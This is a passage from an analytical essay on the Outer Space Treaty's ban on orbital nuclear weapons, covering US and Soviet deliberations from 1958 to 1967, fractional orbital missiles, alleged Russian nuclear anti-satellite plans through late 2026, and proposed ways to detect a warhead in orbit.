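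Early drafters also have to describe something that nobody has built. The Outer Space Treaty's ban covers weapons of mass destruction, so it doesn't apply to conventional weapons in orbit. The cloning protocol was drafted more carefully. A clone made by the Dolly method gets a small amount of DNA from the egg donor, so the protocol defines "genetically identical" as having the same set of genes in the cell nucleus. Someone could still argue that a clone with edited nuclear genes was no longer identical.

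Such gaps matter less if the parties can revise the rules easily. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, expect arrangements that lack good revision procedures to be brittle when circumstances change. Of the four bans, the mining ban has the most active institutions, because the Antarctic states meet every year. The Outer Space Treaty has no scheduled review conference.

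### Leaving when the ban starts to matter

An exit that makes a ban easier to accept also lets a state leave once the banned activity becomes valuable. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a recent example, though it was not preemptive because armies had used mines for decades. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty doesn't let a state at war withdraw until the war ends. Ukraine instead suspended the treaty on 17 July 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Weapons Law*, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Even a strict exit clause may not keep a government in compliance if it thinks its survival is at stake.

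Notice periods are the usual answer to this objection, since they give rivals time to respond. How well they work depends on how quickly a rival can catch up. The Outer Space and Seabed Treaties forbid states from placing the weapons but not from designing or building them on land, so a state could finish its preparations before giving notice. If its rival then needed two years to respond, one year's notice under the Outer Space Treaty would leave the withdrawing state a year ahead, and three months' notice under the Seabed Treaty would leave it 21 months ahead. If the rival could respond within six months, the year's notice would remove the advantage.

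### Three questions that separate the two views

The evidence on each ban can help to decide between the two views if it answers three questions.

1. *Did anyone with the means want the activity at signature?* The first view predicts that nobody did. The second predicts that some officials wanted it, or at least wanted to keep the option, and accepted the ban in return for something or because they could leave later.
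2. *Did the payoff later rise?* If it never did, the ban's survival fits either view.
3. *Did the ban then change what anyone did?* The first view predicts that states will break, reinterpret or leave a ban once it gets in their way. The second predicts that the ban will at least delay them or alter their plans.

A ban can affect decisions even if a state eventually leaves it. Levy and colleagues describe Harald Müller's research on how the ABM Treaty affected American decisions about missile defence and Soviet decisions about an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. In both countries, powerful agencies wanted to do things that would break the treaty. The treaty helped their opponents inside each government, who argued that a violation would endanger an agreement that served the national interest. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that the radar was a breach and later dismantled it.

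## What the United States and the Soviet Union gave up in orbit, 1958 to 1967

A bombardment satellite is a spacecraft that carries a nuclear warhead round the Earth until its owner orders the warhead down. *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958), by the President's Science Advisory Committee, explains that a satellite is always falling, but moves sideways at about 18,000 miles an hour, so the ground curves away beneath it. Anything released from the satellite, whether a feather or a warhead, would keep pace with it instead of dropping to the ground.

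To come down, the warhead has to slow itself with a rocket, which burns this much propellant:

propellant = m × (e^(Δv/u) − 1)

Suppose a warhead and its empty rocket together have a mass of one tonne, the rocket's exhaust leaves at 3 km a second, and the satellite carrying them is 300 km up. Dropping the warhead straight down means cancelling its whole speed of 7.7 km a second. That takes about 12 tonnes of propellant, and another rocket must first lift all of it into orbit. Slowing the warhead by only 0.3 km a second takes about 100 kg. It then lands some 7,000 km further along its path, roughly a quarter of an hour later.

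The second method was practical. According to Buono's *The Cosmic Bomb* (2025), Robert Buchheim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, told Congress that a vertical drop would need far too much propulsion, but that the problem became "entirely reasonable" if the descent could cover several thousand miles. The *Space Handbook* (1959), which Buchheim's team wrote for the House Select Committee on Astronautics and Space Exploration, predicted that rockets adapted from long-range missiles could orbit 10,000 pounds, probably in less than five years. The Soviet Union orbited that much in August 1960, then brought the capsule, with dogs and rats aboard, back to Earth within seven miles of the target.

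### Why missiles did the job better

The US government expected Soviet orbital weapons to be worse than intercontinental missiles on cost, effectiveness, reaction time, choice of targets, vulnerability, working life and control. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set out this judgment in *Soviet Orbital Rockets and the US MOL* (1966), a paper it prepared for talks in Geneva.

Several of these weaknesses follow from the orbit. A low satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, during which the Earth turns by 22.5 degrees, so each pass crosses the equator about 2,500 km west of the one before. A given city may be out of reach for hours. If a satellite could hit that city 5% of the time (an invented figure), its owner would need at least 20 satellites to keep one always in range. The satellite's quarter-hour descent is therefore an advantage over a missile's half-hour flight only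 when the satellite is already in range.

Orbital weapons are also less accurate than missiles. In the example above, a braking error of one metre a second moves the point of impact by more than 10 km. Landing within seven miles of the target was a good result for a capsule carrying animals, and was close enough to destroy a city with a very large bomb, but the missiles of the early 1960s could land within a mile or two. A fault in the braking rocket could also bring a nuclear warhead down on the wrong country.

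Vulnerability is a less clear-cut objection. Anyone with radar can work out where a satellite will be tomorrow, so it cannot hide as a submarine can, but shooting one down was slow in the 1960s. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, describes the two American anti-satellite systems of the time, both of which used nuclear warheads. One needed five hours to respond and could reach only satellites below 200 nautical miles. The other needed 36 hours of tracking first.

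Nuclear explosions in space endangered every country's satellites. Late on 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time, the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 km above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. According to Porteous, the radiation and the electromagnetic pulse damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Those affected included American, Soviet and British spacecraft. The lingering radiation also damaged Telstar, a television relay satellite launched a day after the explosion. On Oahu, nearly 900 miles from the launch site, the explosion knocked out streetlamps and set off burglar alarms.

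Six weeks before the Starfish Prime explosion, President Kennedy had ordered the review that led to the orbital ban, so the dates don't quite fit Porteous's view of the Outer Space Treaty as a product of this shock. The explosion is more likely to have influenced the 1963 test ban. Kennedy was worried about his astronauts, and he told his advisers there was little use in lecturing the Russians about radiation in orbit while the United States added to it.

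### The people who wanted it anyway

In 1958 two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, urged the Pentagon to start research on bombing from orbit. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told them they were out of line and forbade the Air Force to include bombardment in its plans. They objected that the Soviet Union might go ahead, but Quarles didn't change his decision.

Eisenhower soon relaxed the ban on considering bombardment satellites and allowed preliminary studies. Buono lists some of the Air Force's titles, including "Strategic Orbital System" and "Advanced Earth Satellite Weapon System". Most of these studies are still secret, so it's hard to know how seriously they treat the cost. Two Air Force engineers were optimistic about it in the service's journal, writing that if Americans spent the share of national income that the Egyptians had spent on the pyramids,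 they could put the pyramids into orbit. No American design for a bombardment satellite got as far as hardware.

Supporters argued more convincingly that a force in orbit would need few people and bases, and that its owner could call off an attack after ordering it. The journalist Frank Bristow thought that weapons fairly safe from surprise attack would give a president time to check an alarm before firing.

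The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining and deterrence shaped American nuclear strategy, made the most careful case against banning bombardment satellites in advance, in an essay in Goldsen's *Outer space in world politics* (1963). He blamed the public outcry on "intellectual laziness", because people had turned a ban into a test of whether the superpowers were serious about disarmament and had stopped asking what the weapons would do. He compared the campaigners to a man who gives up smoking for his health, then keeps abstaining as a test of will even after learning that smoking is good for him. Schelling didn't expect satellites to replace bombers, missiles or submarines, but he argued that a few of them would make war less likely if they made Khrushchev less sure that he could get away with a surprise attack.

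This is a serious objection to the comparison with missiles, since a weapon that is worse than a missile can still be worth having alongside missiles. Its value depends on what the country already has. Suppose bombers, missiles and submarines each have an independent 10% chance of being wiped out in a surprise attack. The chance of losing all three is 0.1%, and a fourth force with the same odds would cut it to 0.01%. If the country had only bombers, adding the same force would cut the chance from 10% to 1%, a reduction a hundred times larger. Schelling's argument was therefore much stronger in 1958, when the United States had no working intercontinental missiles or missile submarines, than when he published it.

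He also largely left out the rival's response. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned of a "grim game" in which each new space weapon would lead to another built to counter it. Some of those countermeasures would threaten the reconnaissance satellites the United States relied on to count Soviet missiles.

### Kennedy drops the demand for inspection

Until 1962 both superpowers said they would accept a ban on nuclear weapons in space only as part of general disarmament, which neither expected to happen. That spring Canada proposed a separate ban in Geneva without first consulting Washington. On 26 May Kennedy ordered the State Department to set up a committee on space negotiations. In the order, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Action Memorandums (NSAM)*, he gave the importance of reconnaissance satellites as the reason for a careful review.

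The committee unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose a separate ban. It objected that the Canadian proposal had no provision for inspection, but its members didn't much want inspection either. Defence officials feared that foreign inspectors would learn about the secret spy satellites, and nobody could detect a nuclear warhead once it was in orbit. Together, these positions ruled out any ban. In July, Kennedy asked whether the United States really had to insist on inspection "on all subjects", and ordered a study of a simple declaration, which each side would verify with its own intelligence.

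Gilpatric said publicly on 5 September 1962 that the United States had no such programme, in a speech in South Bend, Indiana, that the White House had approved. He said there was no doubt that either country could now put thermonuclear weapons in orbit. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons* quotes him as saying that doing so was "just not rational military strategy for either side in the foreseeable future". He could think of "no greater stimulus" to a Soviet programme than an American one, and he warned that the United States would follow if the Soviet Union went first.

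Gilpatric's reasoning resembles the game in which each state builds a useless weapon only because it fears the other will. The Pentagon's civilian leaders didn't want orbital weapons, and he was trying to make the Soviets think America was less likely to build them.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disagreed with the civilians about the weapon's future. According to Buono, they argued in 1962 that progress might soon make orbital weapons competitive with missiles on land and in submarines. They also argued that a ban would hamper American military work in space, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and give the Soviet Union a "free period" to develop such weapons secretly. In the price formula, the Chiefs put p higher and t lower than the civilians did. Kaysen's memo to the secretary of state and other officials records that Kennedy had the Chiefs'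 comments before him when he approved the policy of seeking a separate ban.

On 17 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet diplomats replied that the United States would have to remove its bases from Europe and Asia before Moscow would agree to a ban. By the following September they had dropped this condition. The Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that his government had been "very wary" of demands for inspection, and Garthoff assured him that there would be none. On 19 September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to agree to a ban. Kennedy welcomed the idea there the next day.

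### The meeting of 8 October 1963

The Committee of Principals, a group of senior American officials who dealt with arms control, now had to decide what kind of promise to make. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records in unusual detail what each agency wanted to keep.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk first discussed what form the agreement should take. Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement, but Rusk proposed a nonbinding General Assembly resolution, with a statement from each government. He said they were starting at the bottom of the ladder of obligations and would see how far up they went. Under Secretary of State George Ball joined them after talking with Kennedy, who also preferred a resolution because it would avoid trouble in Congress.

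The Joint Chiefs preferred the wording "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons". Their representative, General Hamlett, explained that they had wished to reserve the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, understood the aim to be an orbiting defence against missiles, which he thought unlikely to come about. He doubted that any definition could allow such weapons without also allowing ones that could attack cities, since twenty small warheads could do as much damage as one large one.

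Paul Nitze, speaking for the Defense Department, saw no reason to restrict the United States on other weapons, but he admitted that nobody had a clear idea why they needed to leave the interpretation open. Rusk said people would take the phrase to include all nuclear weapons. If the United States could not confirm that when asked, he said, it "had better not go into the arrangement at all". Hamlett, who had already conceded that orbiting even small nuclear weapons would amount to withdrawing, said he thought Rusk was right.

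The Chiefs had asked for an exception and given it up within one meeting, which suggests they valued it as an option and had no particular weapon in mind. Hamlett also worried that a ban on "nuclear weapons" might cover work on nuclear propulsion. The unclear case was Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. Wiesner replied that no one took Orion seriously, and another official pointed out that the test ban had already outlawed it.

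The Chiefs had changed their position on inspection. In 1962 they complained that a ban without inspection would set a bad precedent, but now they opposed accepting inspection in this case. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, didn't want to lose the right to ask for inspection later, so he stressed the need for review and withdrawal. He expected the Soviet Union to want something more permanent.

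Wiesner's alternative to inspection was to count the objects in orbit. He said the arrangement assumed there would be few, and that if 100 to 500 appeared, there would be reason to worry. This rough check made sense because most satellites would be out of range at any moment, so an effective force would need enough of them to be noticeable. Wiesner disliked the exception for missile defence because, once it was legitimate to orbit large numbers of nuclear-armed defensive satellites, nobody could tell a dangerous group from a permitted one.

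The officials spent a good deal of time discussing how to withdraw from a promise that would not bind them. Rusk suggested borrowing from the test ban treaty's withdrawal clause. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser and later one of the scholars Downs and colleagues attacked for their optimism about compliance, warned that copying the clause too closely would make it hard to explain why the promise wasn't a treaty. Rusk also disliked a draft that gave "technological advance" as a ground for reconsidering. He thought this implied that the United States would put such a system in orbit once it had developed one.

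According to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, the committee agreed that the resolution would need a text acceptable to both the United States and the Soviet Union, and that "weapons of mass destruction" would have to include all nuclear weapons. It also agreed that the American statement would leave room to reopen the question of verification and to withdraw if necessary.

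Nine days later the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation. It called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way.

In 1963, a separate committee of 20 officials recommended in the State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s* that the United States deploy no orbital weapons as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but continue research. The committee did not foresee an orbital weapon that would radically shift the military balance in America's favour. If one did appear, it said, the government should consider deploying it unless a binding agreement prohibited it.

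### From resolution to Article IV

A binding agreement followed in 1967, and negotiators had little trouble with the part about weapons in orbit. *A Celestial Magna Carta* (Buono, 2025) describes two drafts from June 1966, an American one that dealt only with the Moon and other celestial bodies and a Soviet one that covered all of space. The Americans soon accepted the wider version, which did not interfere with their plans. The hard bargaining was over access to any future bases on the Moon and to existing stations for tracking satellites. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted an American tracking station to be obliged to host a Soviet one. It dropped this demand, and in return the United States accepted that visits to bases on the Moon would be reciprocal and need advance notice.

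Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty turned Resolution 1884's call for restraint into a legal duty. Its second paragraph allows only peaceful uses of the Moon and other celestial bodies, and forbids bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. No such general rule applies to the space between those bodies. India tried without success to extend the treaty to conventional weapons. Gallagher and Steinbruner write that the treaty does not address most types of anti-satellite weapon.

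The Outer Space Treaty, like Resolution 1884 before it, left states free to build orbital weapons on the ground. In December 1965, after the Soviet Union paraded what it called orbital rockets through Moscow, its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the Americans that the resolution contained "not a word" against developing or producing them. Washington agreed that the parade had broken no express term. Because Article IV of the treaty forbids placing a weapon in orbit, the Johnson administration could also treat fractional orbital bombardment as lawful, since the warhead comes down before completing a circuit.

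The article also does not define a weapon of mass destruction. Arthur Goldberg, who had negotiated the treaty, defined it orally for the Senate as a weapon with a "capability of annihilation" comparable to a nuclear weapon's, such as a bacteriological weapon. JAXA's *Weapon of Mass Destruction* reproduces his definition. When a senator asked about an idea for a satellite that would light up Vietnam all night, Goldberg said the treaty would not affect it at all.

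The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its hearings on 7 and 13 March and 12 April 1967. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the treaty. According to Buono, Wheeler told the senators that it would not reduce American military work in space and would probably lead to much more, because the country would need better reconnaissance to check on the Soviet Union and more research on ways to attack satellites. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded that the Soviet Union could orbit a few nuclear weapons without being caught, but he thought so few would pose no significant threat. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

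Wheeler's testimony does not quite show that the Chiefs had changed their minds about the weapon. Serving officers seldom oppose a president's treaty in public, and Wheeler had good reason to present this one as a case for more money. But he asked for protection against Soviet cheating and did not tell the senators that the country was losing a weapon it needed.

### How much the two governments gave up

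The United States gave up something, but not much. The civilians who made the decision thought orbital bombs were worse than the missiles they already had, and said so both in secret and in public. The Air Force had wanted to explore the weapon in 1958, the Joint Chiefs had argued for keeping the option in 1962, and some support for this remained until the meeting of October 1963. But the president does not seem to have rejected any costed proposal for an orbital weapon because of the ban.

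In return, Washington hoped the Soviet Union would accept spy satellites, which Buono calls the biggest prize of all. The ban does not deserve all the credit for that acceptance, however. Rusk remarked in October 1963 that the Soviet Union seemed to be taking satellite pictures itself, which would have given it a reason to stop complaining anyway.

What the Soviet Union gave up is harder to judge. Its engineers had been working on fractional orbital missiles since 1961, so someone there took bombardment through space seriously, but the treaty did not restrict that work. In 1963 Soviet diplomats pressed for a more formal promise than the Americans wanted, and in 1966 for a wider treaty. They would hardly have done so if their government had planned to keep warheads in permanent orbit. They may also have wanted to restrain a richer rival. In either case, the Soviet Union may have given up very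 little.

The first view explains most of the orbital ban, although the second is needed to explain its terms. Officials who foresaw no use for the weapon weren't certain they would stay right, so they insisted on a non-binding promise, a public record of their right to reconsider and freedom to continue research. They accepted a binding treaty three years later, when it required them to give up even less. By the time the Senate voted, the United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 missile submarines, so a few warheads in orbit would have added almost nothing.

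## Whether the orbital ban has held, 1967 to 2026

Nobody has shown that any country ever put a nuclear weapon in orbit. For the ban's first fifty years, pressure on it came mainly from missiles that fly part of an orbit, which the US government chose to treat as lawful. Since 2022 the pressure has come from a nuclear weapon that American and other Western officials suspect Russia of developing, which would be stationed in orbit to disable satellites. Russia denies developing it.

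### The missile that flew part of an orbit

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs more than 1,000 km above the Earth, and in the 1960s American radars in the far north scanned for it. A fractional orbital missile stays much lower, can come from the south, and fires a braking rocket before it completes an orbit. At a height of 150 km, it would rise over a radar's horizon when it was only about 1,400 km away, roughly three minutes before it arrived. The Soviet version was a modified R-36 missile with a warhead of two to three megatons, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*.

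On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had tested this system. He gave three reasons why the tests did not breach Article IV:

1. The test vehicles carried no warhead, so no nuclear weapon had entered orbit.
2. They came down before completing a full orbit.
3. The treaty does not forbid the development of such weapons.

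Only the second reason would excuse a flight with a live warhead, and it has the least support in the treaty's text. Article IV forbids placing a nuclear weapon in orbit and doesn't mention completing an orbit. State Department officials raised this objection internally, and some members of Congress called the system a violation. The administration overruled its diplomats, and the State Department later said that even a test with a warhead would have been lawful, because a "true" orbital weapon would stay up more permanently. The Space Review attributes this reading less to the treaty's wording than to President Johnson's need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ban survived its first test partly because the United States, which had the most reason to complain, interpreted it narrowly.

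The US government was stricter with its own armed forces. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in orbit to stop incoming missiles. The State Department advised internally that this would breach the treaty, since the warheads would stay in orbit. The advice is modest evidence that the treaty ruled out an option, although the Pentagon doesn't seem to have been close to building the system.

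The Soviet Union deployed 18 fractional orbital missiles, in silos at the Baikonur test range, from 1969. It retired them by early 1983 and, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, never orbited a warhead. By then the missile had lost its main advantage, because from 1970 American satellites could detect the heat of a launch in any direction, and missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive with as little warning. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would also have banned the system and made Moscow dismantle 12 of the 18 launchers. The treaty never entered into force, but both sides said they would respect its limits.

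Article IV probably had little to do with the retirement. Negotiators dealt with the gap McNamara had left by writing a separate ban, which they repeated in the START treaty of 1991. START expired in 2009, and no treaty now in force forbids fractional orbital missiles as such. In March 2018, President Putin showed an animation of the new Sarmat missile flying the long way round the world. The State Department responded by accusing Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but didn't mention Article IV.

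### China's test of 2021

On 27 July 2021 China launched a rocket that carried a hypersonic glide vehicle around the world. The vehicle, which can steer through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, came down in China tens of kilometres from its target. After the *Financial Times* reported a test that October, China's foreign ministry said the country had been testing a reusable spacecraft. In its 2022 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon classed the July flight as a fractional orbital launch of an intercontinental missile and said it covered about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes.

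That distance is about the circumference of the Earth, so McNamara's second reason barely applied to the flight. Lieutenant General Chance Saltzman of the US Space Force pointed out in November 2021 that a vehicle of this kind can stay in orbit as long as its operator chooses. Whether it counts as a permitted missile or a forbidden satellite may therefore depend on what the operator intends. The United States did not accuse China of breaching the treaty, and there is no public evidence that the vehicle carried a nuclear warhead.

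China's likely motive is to evade American missile defence. The interceptors in Alaska and California protect mainly against missiles approaching from the north, so they are less useful against missiles from the south. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China could have 60 fractional orbital missiles by 2035 and Russia 12. The forecast fits the idea that an outclassed weapon becomes attractive when the alternative becomes less effective. But the US interpretation of Article IV allows fractional orbital missiles, so a government worried about missile defence can build those and has less reason to station warheads in orbit. This gap in the ban may have helped to preserve the rest of it.

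### Why a bomb against satellites has a larger payoff

In the 1960s an orbital warhead was a poor way to destroy a city, but a warhead meant for satellites now has far more targets than it did then. When the United States carried out the Starfish Prime test in 1962, about two dozen satellites were in orbit. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026) cites a European Space Agency estimate that about 15,800 are working today. Banks and transport networks depend on satellite signals, and armed forces use satellites for communications, reconnaissance and warning of missile attack.

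Many of the new satellites belong to large constellations, which are hard to attack without a nuclear weapon. The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed a satellite with a non-nuclear missile, but each missile destroys only one. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) counts 7,852 satellites in steady operation in Starlink, the internet constellation that Ukrainian forces have used in the war with Russia. Losing a few would hardly affect the service. Russia has told a UN committee that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure" may become a legitimate target for retaliation.

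One nuclear explosion might disable most of them. Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, modelled a one-megaton explosion 500 km above the South Atlantic. The damage comes in stages:

1. X-rays immediately disable 383 of the 13,306 satellites in the model, or 2.9%.
2. The radioactive debris gives off electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field traps about 47% of them in a belt around the planet.
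3. Satellites pass through this belt again and again. The model assumes that each fails at a total dose of 40 kilorads, which it would absorb in about 22 minutes if it stayed in the most intense part.
4. A quarter of the satellites have failed after one day, 78% after three days and 98% after a week.
5. The dead satellites can't steer. The model expects about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with about one if there had been no explosion.

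These figures are for a burst at close to the most damaging location. The same bomb set off over parts of the Indian Ocean or Indonesia would leave no lasting belt. Petersen and colleagues also assume that civilian satellites can take 10 kilorads and military ones 300, and their dose limit of 40 kilorads is an average across the two groups. A hardened military satellite could therefore take seven and a half times the dose that disables satellites in the model, so the results are a better guide to the effects on commercial services than on military ones. Even so, tripling the limit to 120 kilorads only delays the loss of 97% of satellites to the fifteenth day.

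Stationing the bomb in orbit may still have little payoff, because a ground-based missile could carry the same warhead to the same place. The detonation point in the model is about 11,000 km from Moscow, within the range of an intercontinental missile. A state can keep such a missile ready without breaching any treaty, although exploding the warhead there would breach the 1963 test ban. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces interviewed in Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, thinks that keeping a weapon in orbit is not the best way to carry out such an attack.

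There are two main arguments on the other side. Huber thinks stationing could be attractive to a state facing effective missile defences, especially space-based ones, which might stop a missile on its way up. The United States has been planning such defences since 2025. A weapon already in orbit would also give less warning and could let its owner strike first, according to *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), by Secure World Foundation, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

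The bomb would also disable its owner's satellites and those of friendly countries. This matters more to Russia as it builds its own constellation. On 3 December 2026 the Russian company Bureau 1440 announced the launch of its third group of broadband satellites, according to Sputnik's *Russia's Bureau 1440 Launches 3rd Batch of Low-Earth-Orbit Broadband Satellites* (2026). But Russia still has much less to lose in low orbit than the United States, and a government could value the threat without wanting to carry it out.

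### From Cosmos 2553 to Sputnik-S

Some events since 2022 are undisputed. In February 2022 Russia launched a satellite, Cosmos 2553, into an orbit about 2,000 km up. Few satellites operate at that height because it is in the inner Van Allen belt, where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons. On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained.

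The claims about a weapon rest on unpublished intelligence. In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, and Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. American officials linked the satellite Cosmos 2553 to the project. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, took this to mean that it might carry weapon components for testing in space. Russia says it is a surveillance satellite with a radar. Podvig told Cole that the United States eventually said there was nothing nuclear on board. Both accounts could be right if Russia was testing how a weapon's electronics withstand radiation.

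Some reporting has claimed more than the officials did. Gough (2026), in *Detecting Atomic Weapons in Space*, writes that a US official warned that the 2022 launch may have carried a weapon into space. But the 2024 remark he quotes, by Vipin Narang of the US Defense Department, refers to "the prospect of Russia putting a nuclear weapon in space".

The veto is also weaker evidence of a secret programme than it first appears. The draft resolution urged states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, which goes beyond Article IV, and the Council did not accept an amendment from Russia and China to cover all weapons in space. A government with no secret programme could have objected for either reason, though one with such a programme would have had particular reason to oppose the wording on development.

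The allegations became more specific in November 2026. On 20 November, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) described a new report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Three days later, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* (Lewis, 2026) describes their claims that the satellite has stood fully built near Moscow for several years, that Russia could launch it within 60 days, and that it would be ready for use soon afterwards.

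Lewis also identifies a weakness in the German reports. In different places they say that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. They don't quote the intelligence analysts' own wording or say how confident the analysts were. Even if Russia could put the satellite in orbit within 60 days, it may not have decided to launch it. The warnings date from early November, so the 60 days end in early January 2027.

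Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports groundless and said the country "strictly adheres" to the treaty, while the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they were hardly worth taking seriously. Podvig, who has no stake in the Kremlin's denial, also called the evidence "extremely thin". *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that General Michael Traut, who commands Germany's Space Command, had been more careful in June, speaking of a "suspicion" that Russia may be working on the technology. Several Western governments support the plausible claim that Russia is developing the technology, but it is much less certain that Russia plans to launch within weeks.

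By 5 December 2026 nobody had publicly identified a launch as Sputnik-S. The 3 December rocket took off from Plesetsk, a military launch site, and Russia's defence ministry did not say what it carried, according to Xinhua's *Russia launches Soyuz-2.1b rocket carrying spacecraft* (2026). A company, Bureau 1440, gave the public explanation. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but people outside Russia could not inspect the cargo before launch.

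### One warhead among thousands of satellites

When the United States accepted a ban without inspection, it assumed that small-scale cheating wouldn't matter. A government memo of December 1966, quoted in The Space Review, argued that "a single weapon in space would not upset" the strategic balance.

The memo's argument was sound for bombing cities but not for attacking satellites, since a single warhead may be enough. Counting the objects in orbit, as Wiesner suggested in 1963, doesn't help when companies launch thousands of satellites.

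The treaty gives states a right to visit each other's stations on the Moon, but not to inspect satellites. Under Article X, a state can ask to watch another's launches, but the two must agree on the terms. Porteous describes Program 922, an American project of the 1960s that would have examined satellites at close range and might have carried nuclear detectors. It lost its funding during the Vietnam War and never flew. Otherwise, each country depends on its own intelligence, which it can rarely show to others.

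Inspecting someone else's satellite from nearby may be legal. American officials concluded in 1967 that the Outer Space Treaty does not forbid inspection without harmful interference. They added that a bomb in orbit would not be a peaceful use of space, so its owner could not claim protection for it.

### Detecting a warhead from its neutrons

Danagoulian proposes a way to do this without touching the satellite. Gough reported the paper's publication in *Nature* in July 2026. The method uses the radiation that already surrounds a satellite in the orbit of Cosmos 2553:

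1. Fast protons in the Van Allen belt hit the heavy uranium case of a thermonuclear weapon and knock neutrons out of it. A proton with an energy of one giga-electronvolt releases about 44.
2. In six hours the weapon would give off about 91 billion neutrons. An ordinary satellite is mostly aluminium and lighter materials, which produce very few this way.
3. A small inspecting satellite flies 4 km away with two detector panels, each 30 cm square. A neutron that hits both panels reveals the direction it came from, so the inspector can ignore those rising from the Earth's atmosphere.
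4. The inspector records on average five such neutrons in about a week. The chance of recording at least one is then 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99%.

The inspection distance was partly a political choice. Russian, American and Chinese satellites have passed within 4 to 12 km of one another or of commercial craft without causing a serious crisis. At 1 km the signal would be 16 times as strong, and ten inspectors at that distance could finish the inspection in about an hour.

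Danagoulian gives a false alarm rate of at most 1.1%, but the calculation covers only weapons without shielding. Lead and tungsten also give off neutrons when protons hit them, and nobody has tested the detector in such strong radiation. The method also depends on the unusual orbit of Cosmos 2553. Most satellites fly far lower, where there are fewer fast protons to produce neutrons.

Huber considers the harder problem of finding one warhead hidden in a large constellation. An inspecting satellite would fire a beam of high-energy photons at each target and look for the neutrons that come back. The explosive around a warhead's core slows some of these neutrons, which distinguishes them from the neutrons an ordinary satellite gives off. Huber calculates that 69 inspecting satellites flying alongside their targets could check all of Starlink in five years, with a 90% chance of detecting one warhead.

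A cheaper plan would check a random tenth of the constellation with 17 inspectors. It would have a 37% chance of catching a state that has hidden five warheads. The chance falls to about 9% for a single warhead, the smallest useful violation, because the inspectors would probably never visit the right satellite. The plan also needs the owner's consent, since it involves close approaches and a small dose of radiation. Nobody has yet built a suitable laser for use in space.

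### Inspection before launch

Examining a satellite on the ground would be much easier, because inspectors would have only one object to check and could keep detectors beside it for as long as they needed. Secrecy is still the obstacle, although Porteous thinks it is a smaller one than in the 1960s, when the United States classified even the existence of its spy satellite agency. Inspectors would also need advance notice of nuclear reactors and radioactive batteries, which Article IV permits but which could set off a false alarm.

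A state that means to cheat can refuse inspection. Other governments currently learn nothing from a refusal, because no state accepts inspection. If most countries routinely opened their launches to inspection, governments could at least learn from a refusal which satellites to watch in orbit.

The three institutes published a second report in November 2026. Cotterell says it describes verification as "feasible" but difficult and predicts progress in small steps. Its proposals include joint tests of ways to detect a warhead in orbit, agreed procedures for handling disputed evidence, and invitations to inspect satellites before launch. Their earlier report advised against reopening the treaty and recommended combining several detection methods because no single one is likely to be enough. Cotterell suggests that the United States, Russia and China could discuss the subject in the nuclear-risk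 talks they recently agreed to hold.

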